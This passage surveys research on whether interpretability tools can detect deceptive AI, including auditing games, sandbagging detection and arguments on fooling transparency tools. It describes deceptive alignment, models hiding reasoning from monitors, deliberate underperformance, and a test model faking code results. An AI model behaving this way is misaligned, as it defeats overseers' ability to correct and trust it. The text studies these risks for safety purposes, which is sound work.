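The results also don't show that the newer models' concepts are unfamiliar to people. A unit that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies is hard to predict, but each of these is familiar. A low score could mean that a unit mixes familiar concepts, responds to something invisible, or represents a concept people have never formed. Better tools may separate a mixture. They can make an invisible pattern visible, but someone would still have to learn what it means. An unfamiliar concept would remain hard to understand even with perfect tools.

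### Do larger language models have clearer features?

Olah's theory predicts that units will represent clearer concepts as models grow. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri et al., 2026) found that this happens to only some neurons.

Researchers studied language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and vision models with up to 5 billion. For each pair of similar-sized models from different families, they ran the same inputs through both and compared how the neurons responded. They called two neurons Rosetta neurons if each was the other's closest match. Neurons that recur across models probably reflect something in the data rather than an accident of one model's training.

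The number of Rosetta neurons, R, grew with the total number of neurons, x, according to

R = c·x^α

where c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is below 1, larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a 50-fold increase. If α is 0.6, that increase multiplies the number of Rosetta neurons by about 10 and cuts their share to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks showed no such pattern.

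The Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models, each tending to respond to a single coherent thing. Many specialized in areas such as code or mathematics. The other neurons remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition among features for neurons. A larger model can give more of its most useful features their own neurons, but it also learns many more minor features, which have to share neurons.

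So whether a larger model is easier to understand depends on which neurons a researcher looks at. This might help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement. They chose units at random, and most units chosen that way in a large model would respond to a mix of concepts. For an auditor, the pattern is mildly encouraging about common, important concepts but discouraging about rare ones, which could easily include a model's reasons for misbehaving in unusual circumstances.

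Sparse autoencoders can separate some of the mixtures, so they offer a fairer test of whether people can understand a model's concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that they produce interpretable features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. This makes it unlikely that familiar concepts disappear in larger models, though the paper also reports that rarer concepts require larger autoencoders to pick out.

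There is little evidence on whether the features become clearer as models grow. In a side experiment, *SAIF* (2025) found that an autoencoder with about 16,000 features extracted almost nothing interpretable from a model with 2 billion parameters, while even the smallest autoencoders worked well on models with 8 and 9 billion. That fits the rising part of Olah's curve. But an autoencoder with about 65,000 features also worked well on the small model, so the first autoencoder had probably failed to recover concepts that were there, a possibility Filan had warned about.

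The strongest claim that scale helps models use concepts people can understand comes from models trained to use human concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts at the company Guide Labs and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. They trained language models to predict these labels as well as the text. They also built the models so that the score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions, including those of individual concepts.

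Across a thousandfold range of computing power, larger models predicted the concepts more accurately, and more of their output depended on those concepts. The loss in performance was small and did not grow with scale. The team's largest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored within about 10 per cent of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. OpenAI's sparse models lost far more performance.

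These results count against Wei Dai's fear that training for readability might be impossible, and against the idea that models must use less familiar concepts as they become more capable. But Guide Labs rewarded its models for moving towards human concepts, so the results don't show that an ordinary model would do so without that reward. A model can also get better at using the 33,000 labelled concepts while learning others outside the library.

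None of these studies covers a language model nearly as capable as the best ones of late 2026. The best evidence about concepts beyond human knowledge still comes from board games.

### What chess champions learned from AlphaZero

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. The surprise is weak evidence that AlphaGo used a concept unfamiliar to people, although people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. The program might have used familiar ideas and calculated further ahead than a person could.

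Go players have since learned a good deal from programs stronger than AlphaGo. In his 2020 review, Filan noted that the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning had changed players' minds about which corner sequences favoured which side. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs. Researchers didn't even know whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the only part of Go with a satisfactory theory.

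Researchers have had more success with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to predict more than 100 human chess concepts, such as whether a player is in check or how well a king is protected. Many were easy to predict, and AlphaZero also came to value the pieces roughly as people do. A network can therefore learn human concepts because they are useful for the task, and not only because people supplied the training data.

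For some concepts, the results follow the last part of Olah's curve. As AlphaZero improved, it became easier and then harder to predict from its activations how a conventional chess program would score the threats in a position. The count of each side's material also became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may have moved on to better concepts, but it could also have been getting closer to what human experts mean by a threat, which the conventional program's formulas only approximate. McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns in the later layers without deciding in advance what to look for, and they couldn't explain most of what they found.

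Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people lacked. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines that it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at step t of the better and the worse line, they looked for the simplest list of weights v that satisfied

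v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for every t

Here "simplest" means that the sizes of the weights have the smallest possible total, which leaves most weights at zero. The resulting direction in the network's activity is stronger throughout the line AlphaZero prefers.

Many of these directions were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them. It first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions and apply it to new ones, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The team then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games, leaving fewer than two in every 100 of the original candidates.

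Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
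| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25 per cent on the first set of puzzles to 47 per cent on the second. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With so few players and no comparison group, the study is a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think the latter is less likely because professional players already look for such moves.

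The concepts were unfamiliar but understandable. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness in front of the enemy king, then retreats it on the next move. Several moves later, it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual piece values, and gets a long-term advantage because of that weakness. Chess players know each of these ideas, but the combination is unusual. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", and found one idea hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

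This is close to what Olah had guessed about AlphaGo Zero. It also counts against the strongest reading of Christiano's claim, because people learned from the internals of a system that plays far better than they do. But they learned individual ideas, which is much less than deeply understanding how AlphaZero chooses its moves. The study also can't show how much of what AlphaZero learned is too hard for people to understand, because the team excluded every concept that its AI student failed to learn.

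The grandmasters also learned to use the concepts without anyone being able to define them. Schut and colleagues describe the concepts, but warn that the descriptions may not capture everything and that it isn't obvious what the examples of a concept have in common. A chess player can find better moves without a definition, but an auditor would have to decide whether a concept was dangerous, usually without a set of puzzles with known answers to check their understanding.

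## Could a deceptive model mislead the tools?

Researchers who studied AlphaZero struggled to define its concepts, but its training didn't reward it for hiding them. Image classifiers weren't rewarded for hiding anything either. InceptionV1 was trained only to label photographs, and its training gave it no information about the people who built it. Its pictures could still mislead researchers by accident. The first picture of its fur detector, for example, looked like a dog's head. Researchers corrected the mistake by looking at more pictures, and the network did nothing to prevent this.

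If an AGI had aims that its developers would remove if they found them, it would have a reason to hide those aims from an auditor. Neither success nor failure with InceptionV1 could show whether the tools would work on such a system.

### Overseers who know less than the model

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a simple version of the worry, which he called the informed oversight problem. MIRI made it one of the eight problems in Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems the same year. An overseer has to judge the work of an AI system that may know things the overseer doesn't. Suppose the system hands in a story it copied from an obscure book. The overseer, who has never seen the book, gives the story 9 out of 10 but would have given it 0 if they had known it was copied. Training the system on these ratings would teach it to copy.

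One remedy is to let the overseer see the system's thoughts as well as the story. According to *Informed oversight*, a reference page on the problem, the overseer would then need to understand something about how the system's mind is built, and a solution that didn't require this would be better. Interpretability researchers try to provide that understanding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took the worry further in *Cognitive steganography*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, and the article applies the idea to thoughts. An AGI that was already deceiving its programmers would have a reason to make its reasoning unreadable, so that their monitoring tools would not reveal its plans. In the example of the copied story, by contrast, the overseer only has to learn to read the evidence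 in the system's reasoning.

### When behaving well is a strategy

Yudkowsky's system has different aims from its programmers, and it deceives them so that they won't find out and change those aims. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains how this kind of deception could arise during training. A mesa-optimizer, or learned system that pursues goals, might have a different goal from the one that training rewards. If it learned that training would change it for scoring badly, it could act as if it shared the rewarded goal until it was no longer at risk of being changed. The paper calls this deceptive alignment.

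In the paper's example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training leaves its goal unchanged, and it can go to B in the other three. An agent that knows all this will therefore go to A until training can no longer change it, and then go to B.

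This requires three conditions, and changing the example shows why:

- The agent's goal must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. An agent that cares only about the current episode goes straight to B, and training corrects it.
- It must know roughly what training rewards and that it is under selection for it. Otherwise it has no reason to hold back.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end. If all five episodes were training, going to A every time would gain it nothing.

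The second condition no longer looks very hard to meet. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda said that models know they are language models and know that someone is probably monitoring their written reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites evidence that advanced models can behave differently when developers are evaluating them. The first condition is harder to assess. Hubinger and his co-authors weren't sure what would produce such long-lasting goals, but thought the most likely cause was training on tasks where an agent's actions affect later episodes.

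A long record of good behaviour is little comfort if all three conditions hold. In another 2019 post, Hubinger calculated how much such a record is worth against ordinary random failures. Suppose that a model has behaved acceptably n times in training, that developers start with no idea of its failure rate, and that deployment is just like training. The probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is then

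P = m/(m + n + 1)

After a million good answers, the estimated chance of at least one bad answer is about 0.1 per cent over the next thousand uses and 50 per cent over the next million. The estimated chance of a bad episode is also 50 per cent for the agent in the grid, which has had two good episodes and has three to come. But that agent is certain to go to B, because it treats deployment differently from training. Looking inside a model seemed so attractive because estimates based on past behaviour can miss this.

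However, an auditor's findings there may be ambiguous. *Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes a system that has adopted the rewarded goal from one that merely represents it. Both need an accurate representation of corner A, so an auditor can't tell them apart by finding one. The CoinRun agent had a good coin detector and still ran past the coin, even though it wasn't deceptive.

### Barnett's car classifier

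By November 2019 several researchers were optimistic about using transparency tools to catch deception. Matthew Barnett argued that the tools themselves might be the weak point. In Barnett's model, a transparency tool T turns a network m into a description, and an overseer O reads the description and decides whether the network is deceptive:

m → T(m) → O(T(m))

The overseer may be as intelligent as the network but can't read its weights, and so depends entirely on the description.

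Barnett's first premise is that a useful description must be much simpler than the network. If so, some different networks will have the same description. An overseer who sees only that description must reach the same verdict on all of them, however intelligent the overseer is.

The second premise is that the missing details can matter. Barnett imagined an advanced classifier that recognizes cars and has separate routines for bright and dim pictures, because cars look different at night. A tool's summary might reasonably omit the check for dim light. But suppose the developers train the classifier on daytime pictures and deploy it at night, and it behaves well only by day. The summary then lacks a detail that matters, and the overseer approves the network.

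Barnett argued that even a good tool would include this check only if it could identify the check as important, which requires understanding where the developers would use the classifier. In a large network with thousands of such branches, this takes a lot of judgement. A tool with that much judgement could report "this model is deceptive", leaving the overseer with nothing to do. So either the tool is weak enough for a deceptive model to fool it, or it is already a deception detector, and developers might as well train one directly.

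Barnett's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Two networks can safely share a description if both are honest or both are deceptive, so leaving out detail is harmless if it doesn't affect the verdict. A short description also doesn't have to leave anything out permanently. In Filan's layered pseudocode, the top level is brief, but the overseer can expand any step, such as the lighting check, to see what follows from it. The tool would need to be accurate, but the overseer could interpret its output, just as a doctor interprets an X-ray that the machine can't.

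A very large network still has too many steps for anyone to expand them all, so a person or a program has to choose which ones to examine. Making that choice requires the judgement that Barnett thought the tool would lack.

### The comparison with forgers and detectives

Barnett supported the argument with a comparison to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. A generator G turns random noise z into a fake picture G(z), and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture is real. In the standard version, the discriminator tries to increase this quantity and the generator tries to reduce it:

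E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real picture and E means an average. Suppose someone tries to help the discriminator by replacing each picture with a report on its shadows and lighting. The generator no longer has to make realistic pictures, only ones with an unremarkable report. The discriminator could see the picture as well as the report, but then the report adds little, because the discriminator could have learned to check shadows by itself.

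This illustrates well what can go wrong when an overseer sees only a summary, but it is a weaker argument for training a deception detector directly. A discriminator has an endless supply of labelled examples because the training program can label each picture as real or fake, whereas nobody has a collection of AGIs labelled "honest" and "deceptive". In reply to Barnett, Shah asked what examples a deception detector would learn from, and why it would still work on the real systems that developers cared about.

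The comparison also fits poorly when the overseer is human, which Barnett called the argument's biggest weakness. A discriminator sees the whole picture and could learn to do without a report on shadows, but a person can tell almost nothing from looking at millions of weights and could never learn to read them directly. Barnett thought the argument still held, because the tools would have to be strong enough that a model couldn't exploit their weaknesses. Barnett also thought such tools could help catch deception.

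### Catching deception before it starts

Hubinger agreed with Barnett about the worst case. He wrote that if a model is already plotting against its developers and working out how to fool their tools, there is not much hope of detecting it. Barnett was more optimistic on this point, and thought an overseer could probably still detect deception unless the model was much smarter than the overseer.

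But Hubinger wanted to use the tools earlier, to keep training from producing such a model. The tools would then have to work only on the networks that training might pass through, rather than on every possible network. A model needs a goal that extends beyond the current episode before it can be deceptively aligned. Hubinger hoped to detect such a goal forming while the model still had no strategy for hiding it. In the grid example, developers would look for the moment when the agent's goal began to include reaching B in later episodes.

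Arbital similarly proposes a tool for detecting an AGI's intention to defeat its monitoring tools. With luck, the AGI would form that intention before it had succeeded, so this might be the most important tool of all. If developers can exactly reproduce the system's earlier states, they can also search them months later with better tools. A deceptive system could prepare for the tools it knows about, but preparing for ones that nobody has invented would be harder.

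Shah agreed with Hubinger, provided that deception develops gradually. Tools that would fail against a fully deceptive model might still detect the first signs of deception in a model that was changing slowly. If a model changed from harmless to fully deceptive between two inspections, Hubinger's plan would fail. Nobody knew in 2019 whether gradual or sudden change was more likely, and the theory doesn't imply either.

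Hubinger's plan also requires a tool that can recognize how far ahead a goal extends. The best example of researchers finding anything like a goal inside an agent is the Sokoban network, whose goals were coloured squares on a board. The tool wouldn't have to overcome deliberate deception, but nobody has built one that works on a general-purpose model. Developers who used the tool's results to steer training would also risk teaching the model to pass its checks.

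### Why a malign failure might leave traces

Christiano had given a different reason for hope in February 2018, in a post about preventing AI systems from ever failing catastrophically. He doubted that testing alone could do this. If it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find a system's Nth way of failing, testers would find the tenth in 17 minutes but need about 35,000 years to find the fortieth, and the system might fail that way in real use sooner.

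Christiano thought researchers were more likely to find malign failures through transparency, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, than benign ones, such as honest mistakes. Training makes a part of a network intelligent only by improving what that part does on the training data, so a part that does nothing in training can't become intelligent. A malign failure must therefore come from machinery that is active in training but behaves differently under other conditions.

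To illustrate this, he imagined that aliens had set up human evolution to produce mathematicians. If the aliens only tested people's behaviour, they might conclude that people always faithfully solve the problems they are given. If they looked inside people's heads, they might discover that people solve the problems only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape. These reasons would be present in people's thoughts during the tests, even though they hadn't yet affected the answers.

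Barnett's classifier could do something clever at night only by using abilities that it also used by day. It would also have to check the lighting in daytime pictures. An auditor could therefore study its activity on ordinary training pictures, without imagining every picture it might ever see. This would greatly narrow the search, which would help with the problem of labour. But an honest classifier might check the lighting too, so the auditor would still have to work out what the check was for.

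One commenter thought Christiano was assuming that AI systems would generalize badly beyond their training data. Christiano denied this and said his claim was only about where a model's intelligence comes from. The commenter also thought that transparency could add safety but probably not guarantee it, since nobody could be sure that the tools revealed every possible failure in a form people understood. Christiano warned that the argument was extremely subtle, and he expected it to work much better with an amplified overseer.

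### Auditing games

All of this was theoretical, but Olah's team had a way to practise finding hidden changes to a network, which Hubinger described in 2019. One researcher secretly altered an image classifier, for instance to make it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another, the auditor, had to use only interpretability tools to work out what had changed, without looking at the network's mistakes. In his 2020 review, Filan asked how well the auditors had done, but the team doesn't seem to have published an answer.

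Samuel Marks and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, played a version of the game with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained the model to exploit flaws in how training rewards its answers, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The result was encouraging, but it came from only one model, and people who know the objective can't repeat the test.

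Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got around this in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They taught half the models their behaviour through example conversations and half through documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of each group.

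The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the team counted a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which uses only the target's outputs, raised this to 58 per cent by having another model write a varied set of text openings for the target to continue.

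The team also tested five "white-box" tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. The table compares their average success rate with that of chat alone.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confessing | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point of difference |
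| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

White-box tools therefore helped only on the easiest group of models. But no tool of any kind raised the success rate on the hardest group by more than 2.1 points.

Part of the problem was the agent's limited skill. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the task. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't follow up this good clue and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the autoencoder pointed the agent towards AI regulation, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two output-based tools. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better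 use of such clues. The white-box tools that read activations also worked from only 50 general-purpose prompts, which don't help much in finding a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

### Finding models that underperform on purpose

White-box methods did better in a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on sandbagging, which is when a model hides how capable it is. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few.

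A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the referee could confirm that they had the ability they were hiding. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the blue team, a group of similar size that had to identify the sandbagging models. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90 per cent confident about each sandbagging model, be no more than 50 per cent suspicious of any harmless one, and support its accusations with evidence the referee could follow.

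In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. The probes had correctly signalled deception in a sandbagging model on many tests, and Taylor and colleagues judge them significantly more effective than methods that look only at outputs. But the probes also gave false alarms, and the team found them hard to calibrate and explain, so it didn't know when to trust them.

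In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on one correctly answered test question was enough to restore the full ability of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the team still couldn't reliably tell them apart. It classified only two of the five correctly, about as many as random guessing would on average. Developers could use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it. They would still want to know, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

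White-box methods probably looked better here than in *AuditBench* because the blue team knew what it was looking for and could train a probe in advance, whereas the agent in *AuditBench* had to work out what might be wrong. The model's outputs were also less useful here, since a model that does badly on purpose can look just like a weak one, while a model that flatters people has to do it where an auditor can see. These results fit Google DeepMind's experience that probes work well when researchers know what they want to detect.

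### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Many people thought interpretability was the best hope against deception because a sophisticated model can output whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal computations should be much harder. Nanda once believed this, but in 2025 he argued against it in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, partly in response to an essay by Amodei.

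Nanda accepts that behaviour is an unreliable guide but thinks people have held interpretability to a lower standard. By "reliable" he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect current lines of research to achieve this for systems far more intelligent than people. Most of his reasons would apply even if models never tried to hide anything. The tools miss features and make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain many minor, messy rules of thumb alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception relies on the cleaner mechanisms, but he isn't sure. If a model deliberately made its reasoning harder to read, that would add to these problems.

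The hardest thing is to show that a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding one is important evidence, but an auditor who finds none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether understanding 99 per cent of a model, or even 99.99 per cent, would be enough to rule one out.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception in it. A faithful explanation would then replace the model, much as Goh had wanted in 2019. But another commenter said that existing explanations covered at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they addressed. In a further reply, someone worried that the explanation itself could carry something harmful, for example in the exact strengths of its features, but thought the main problem was whether anyone could reach 99.9 per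 cent.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one defence among several. If two checks each miss 20 per cent of deceptive models and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent get past both. If both checks miss the same models, 20 per cent still get through. A tool that examines a model's internals is therefore worth having even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, as long as it makes different mistakes.

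Researchers can also combine interpretability with testing. Nanda suggested altering a model's activations to remove its awareness of being tested. When Anthropic studied this awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, simple changes to the activations worked better than more complex methods, according to a summary of a talk by Nanda (2025) in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

His pessimistic forecast covers only what human researchers will achieve. He says he can't predict what large numbers of AGIs might do if they worked on the problem. He also thinks less powerful systems, which could still be very dangerous, will probably be much easier to check.

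### Planted flaws and real ones

The results of the auditing games may not carry over to a model that became deceptive on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess in words, but that training didn't teach them to mislead tools that read activations. When such a tool failed, the most likely reasons were the limitations of the tool and the agent. The sandbagging game came closer to Barnett's worry, because some of the harmless models' odd habits confused the probes. But the red team chose those habits, and the models weren't working out how the probes could fail.

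Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity. A flaw that developed throughout ordinary training might be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues warn that a few training examples may restore a password-locked model's abilities more easily than the abilities of a model that is sandbagging in pursuit of a goal.

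Real deception could also be easier to find in some ways. The red team built underperformance into its models, so the models didn't have to reason about when to underperform. The AI Security Institute points out that a deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to do so, and this reasoning might reveal the deception.

Asking a test model about its goals, or having it continue a suggestive sentence, can work surprisingly well. But one commenter on Nanda's post noted that researchers put little effort into how their test models present themselves, whereas companies train commercial chatbots intensively to seem friendly. If that training makes a chatbot's words less revealing without changing its internal activity as much, white-box tools could be more useful on commercial models than they were in *AuditBench*.

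## Does seeing inside a model make it safe?

An auditing game ends when the auditor names the planted flaw, but a developer who finds a flaw in a real model still has to respond, for example by discarding the model, retraining it or limiting what people can use it for. Olah's hopes for auditing, deliberate design and feedback on process all depended on this response. Several people had doubts about it that would apply even if the tools got much better.

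### Why partial understanding may not add security

In late 2019, Ben Pace distinguished useful systems from secure ones. A useful system works under ordinary conditions, while a secure one also works when somebody capable is trying to make it fail. Most engineers can concentrate on usefulness, because a badly designed bridge may collapse but doesn't search for its own weak points and hide them from inspectors. Pace thought an AGI with the wrong aims might do that. Making it more capable would also strengthen whatever in it was working against its developers, so security would become their main problem.

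Pace's example is a prison whose inmates do office work. Once the guards can see into block 17, they can reward good work there and punish plotting, so the inmates do more useful work. But inmates who had planned to dig a tunnel from block 17 will dig it from block 18 instead.

How much partial transparency helps depends on why things go wrong. Suppose a prison's guards can see into 19 of its 20 cell blocks. If accidents are equally common in every block, the guards notice 95 per cent of them. But inmates who know which block is hidden can dig their tunnels there, and the guards may not notice any.

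The comparison may make hiding look too easy, because inmates can dig through the floor of any block, while plotting can move only to a part of the network that can do the same job. Paul Christiano had also argued that dangerous behaviour needs machinery that is active on ordinary training data, where auditors can study it. But nobody knew how much of a network researchers would have to understand before hiding became difficult. By Pace's argument, progress short of that point could add a lot of usefulness but no security.

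Pace applied this to Olah's work in a comment under Hubinger's post. Even if researchers turned a network into readable code, they would still face the problem that a large program is typically very hard to secure when somebody else wrote it without security in mind. Pace wanted the team to explain how dangerous optimization gets into a network, and what would allow people to find and remove it without using unreasonable resources.

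### Had understanding made networks more useful?

Pace assumed that transparency would at least make AI systems more useful, but in 2019 there was little sign that it did. In a comment on the same post, Steven Byrnes suggested that understanding a particular trained network helps with safety, while understanding why one network design works better than another mostly helps with capabilities. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind of understanding to produce the second. Researchers learn from most experiments only whether the error went up or down, and they could learn far more by looking inside the network.

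His own example was discouraging. In InceptionV1, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests that adding neurons there would help the network recognize shapes. While his team was working this out, someone else added many layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

Raymond Arnold, who also commented on the post, worried that researchers might learn enough to build an AGI before they learned enough to build a safe one. Olah thought interpretability was so far behind trial and error as a way to improve models that it would be useful in other ways well before it sped up AI progress. That lag was bad for deliberate design but reassuring about Arnold's concern. Hubinger accepted that interpretability would probably speed up progress somewhat. But he argued that if it made the fastest route to AGI safer, even developers who ignored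 safety would benefit.

Shah distrusted Arnold's worry because it depended on a more complicated model of the world than the claim that people build better things when they understand them. He also found its implications odd. If developers were bound to reach the dangerous middle stage first, the best plan might be to race through it, or to work in secret until they knew how to build a safe system.

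Interpretability has since become more useful to model designers. Potts points to the detailed study of attention mechanisms, which has led to numerous fundamental improvements in models. These improvements are good evidence that such analysis is useful, which Pace had never denied, but they don't show that the improved models are any harder for a hostile part of themselves to exploit.

### Avoiding an adversary in the first place

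Shah agreed with Pace that developers facing a powerful adversary need security. He strengthened the argument by pointing out that developers who use transparency tools during training select for models whose plotting the tools can't detect.

He thought they should avoid creating the adversary. They could make sure that their systems were trying to do what people wanted or, if they couldn't, keep the systems from becoming too powerful or not build them at all. It seemed very weird to him to assume that a system would be both hostile and far more powerful than people and then look for a way to secure it, which he thought should be the last resort.

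Like Hubinger's plan to catch deceptive alignment while it is still forming, this makes the tools' task easier. Shah admitted that the tools could still miss only very few of the failures that could turn a model into an adversary. Suppose a developer trains 50 models, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming an adversary unnoticed. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent.

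Shah and Pace were mostly describing different points in time. Pace's argument is strongest once a model is already hostile, and Shah's plan is to act before then. Shah said his whole reply assumed gradual progress in AI, and that he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump.

### MIRI's search for transparent foundations

According to Shah, MIRI wanted security for a different reason. It thought that any sufficiently powerful optimization leads to extreme outcomes, whether or not the system doing it is hostile.

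MIRI's 2018 remark that an AGI built on current principles would be "too opaque to align in practice" was part of Soares's explanation of why MIRI didn't work on making existing systems more robust, meaning more reliable when conditions change. His reason was that even major progress on robustness would leave these systems too opaque. He assumed that opacity is the problem, and Olah would have agreed. People often treat the remark as a verdict on interpretability, but it doesn't address whether good enough tools could remove the opacity afterwards.

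Other parts of the update give more reason to doubt that they could. Human brains evolved without anyone understanding how they worked. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but people developed goals of their own and invented birth control. MIRI feared that developers would similarly reach AGI by searching through enormous numbers of possible systems, and that the resulting system would optimize for something other than what they had selected it for.

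MIRI also thought that researchers lacked the concepts to describe such a system. AlphaGo seems unlikely to take over the world partly because it reasons only about a Go board, whereas a dangerous system would reason about the real world. A hunter-gatherer with confused ideas about spirits in the forest reasons about the real world in a way that a chess program doesn't, but MIRI's researchers couldn't define the difference precisely. Without a definition, an auditor with a complete list of a network's features may not know which ones to worry about. MIRI compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had discovered calculus or Newton's laws.

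MIRI wanted its new, transparent foundations to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, but it wasn't trying to match existing systems in speed or efficiency. MIRI warned in the update that the new algorithms were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and kept the technical details private.

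The programme did not produce a replacement. MIRI announced in its 2020 strategy update that the programme had largely failed, and it has since moved most of its effort to policy and public communication. The failure is some evidence that transparent foundations are hard to find, but it is not evidence that researchers can make opaque ones safe. MIRI could have been right about existing systems and wrong to expect that it could find an alternative in time. Because MIRI kept the work private, outsiders can't easily judge how close it came.

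### Training against the tool

Christiano had asked in February 2018 what developers should do when transparency reveals a possible catastrophe. Knowing about the problem is useful, but it would be better to fix it, and the natural way is to create examples of the situation in which the model would fail and train it to behave well on them.

He warned that this puts much more stress on the tools. After many rounds of finding failures and training them away, the only ones left may be those people can't understand. Developers using the tools would then find nothing wrong and have no way to tell this from success. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) had raised a similar concern about rewarding a model for how it looks in an interface.

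An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of remedy can matter. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw, and a tool detects 80 per cent of the flaws with no false alarms. It flags 160 models and misses 40.

If the developers discard every flagged model, 840 models remain, and 40 of them are flawed. If they instead train the flagged models until the tool no longer flags them, the training might repair half of their flaws and hide the other half. All 1,000 models would then pass, but 80 would have hidden flaws and another 40 would have flaws that the tool never detected.

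| What the developers do | Models that pass | Flawed models among them | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard flagged models | 840 | 40 | 4.8% |
| Train flagged models until they pass | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

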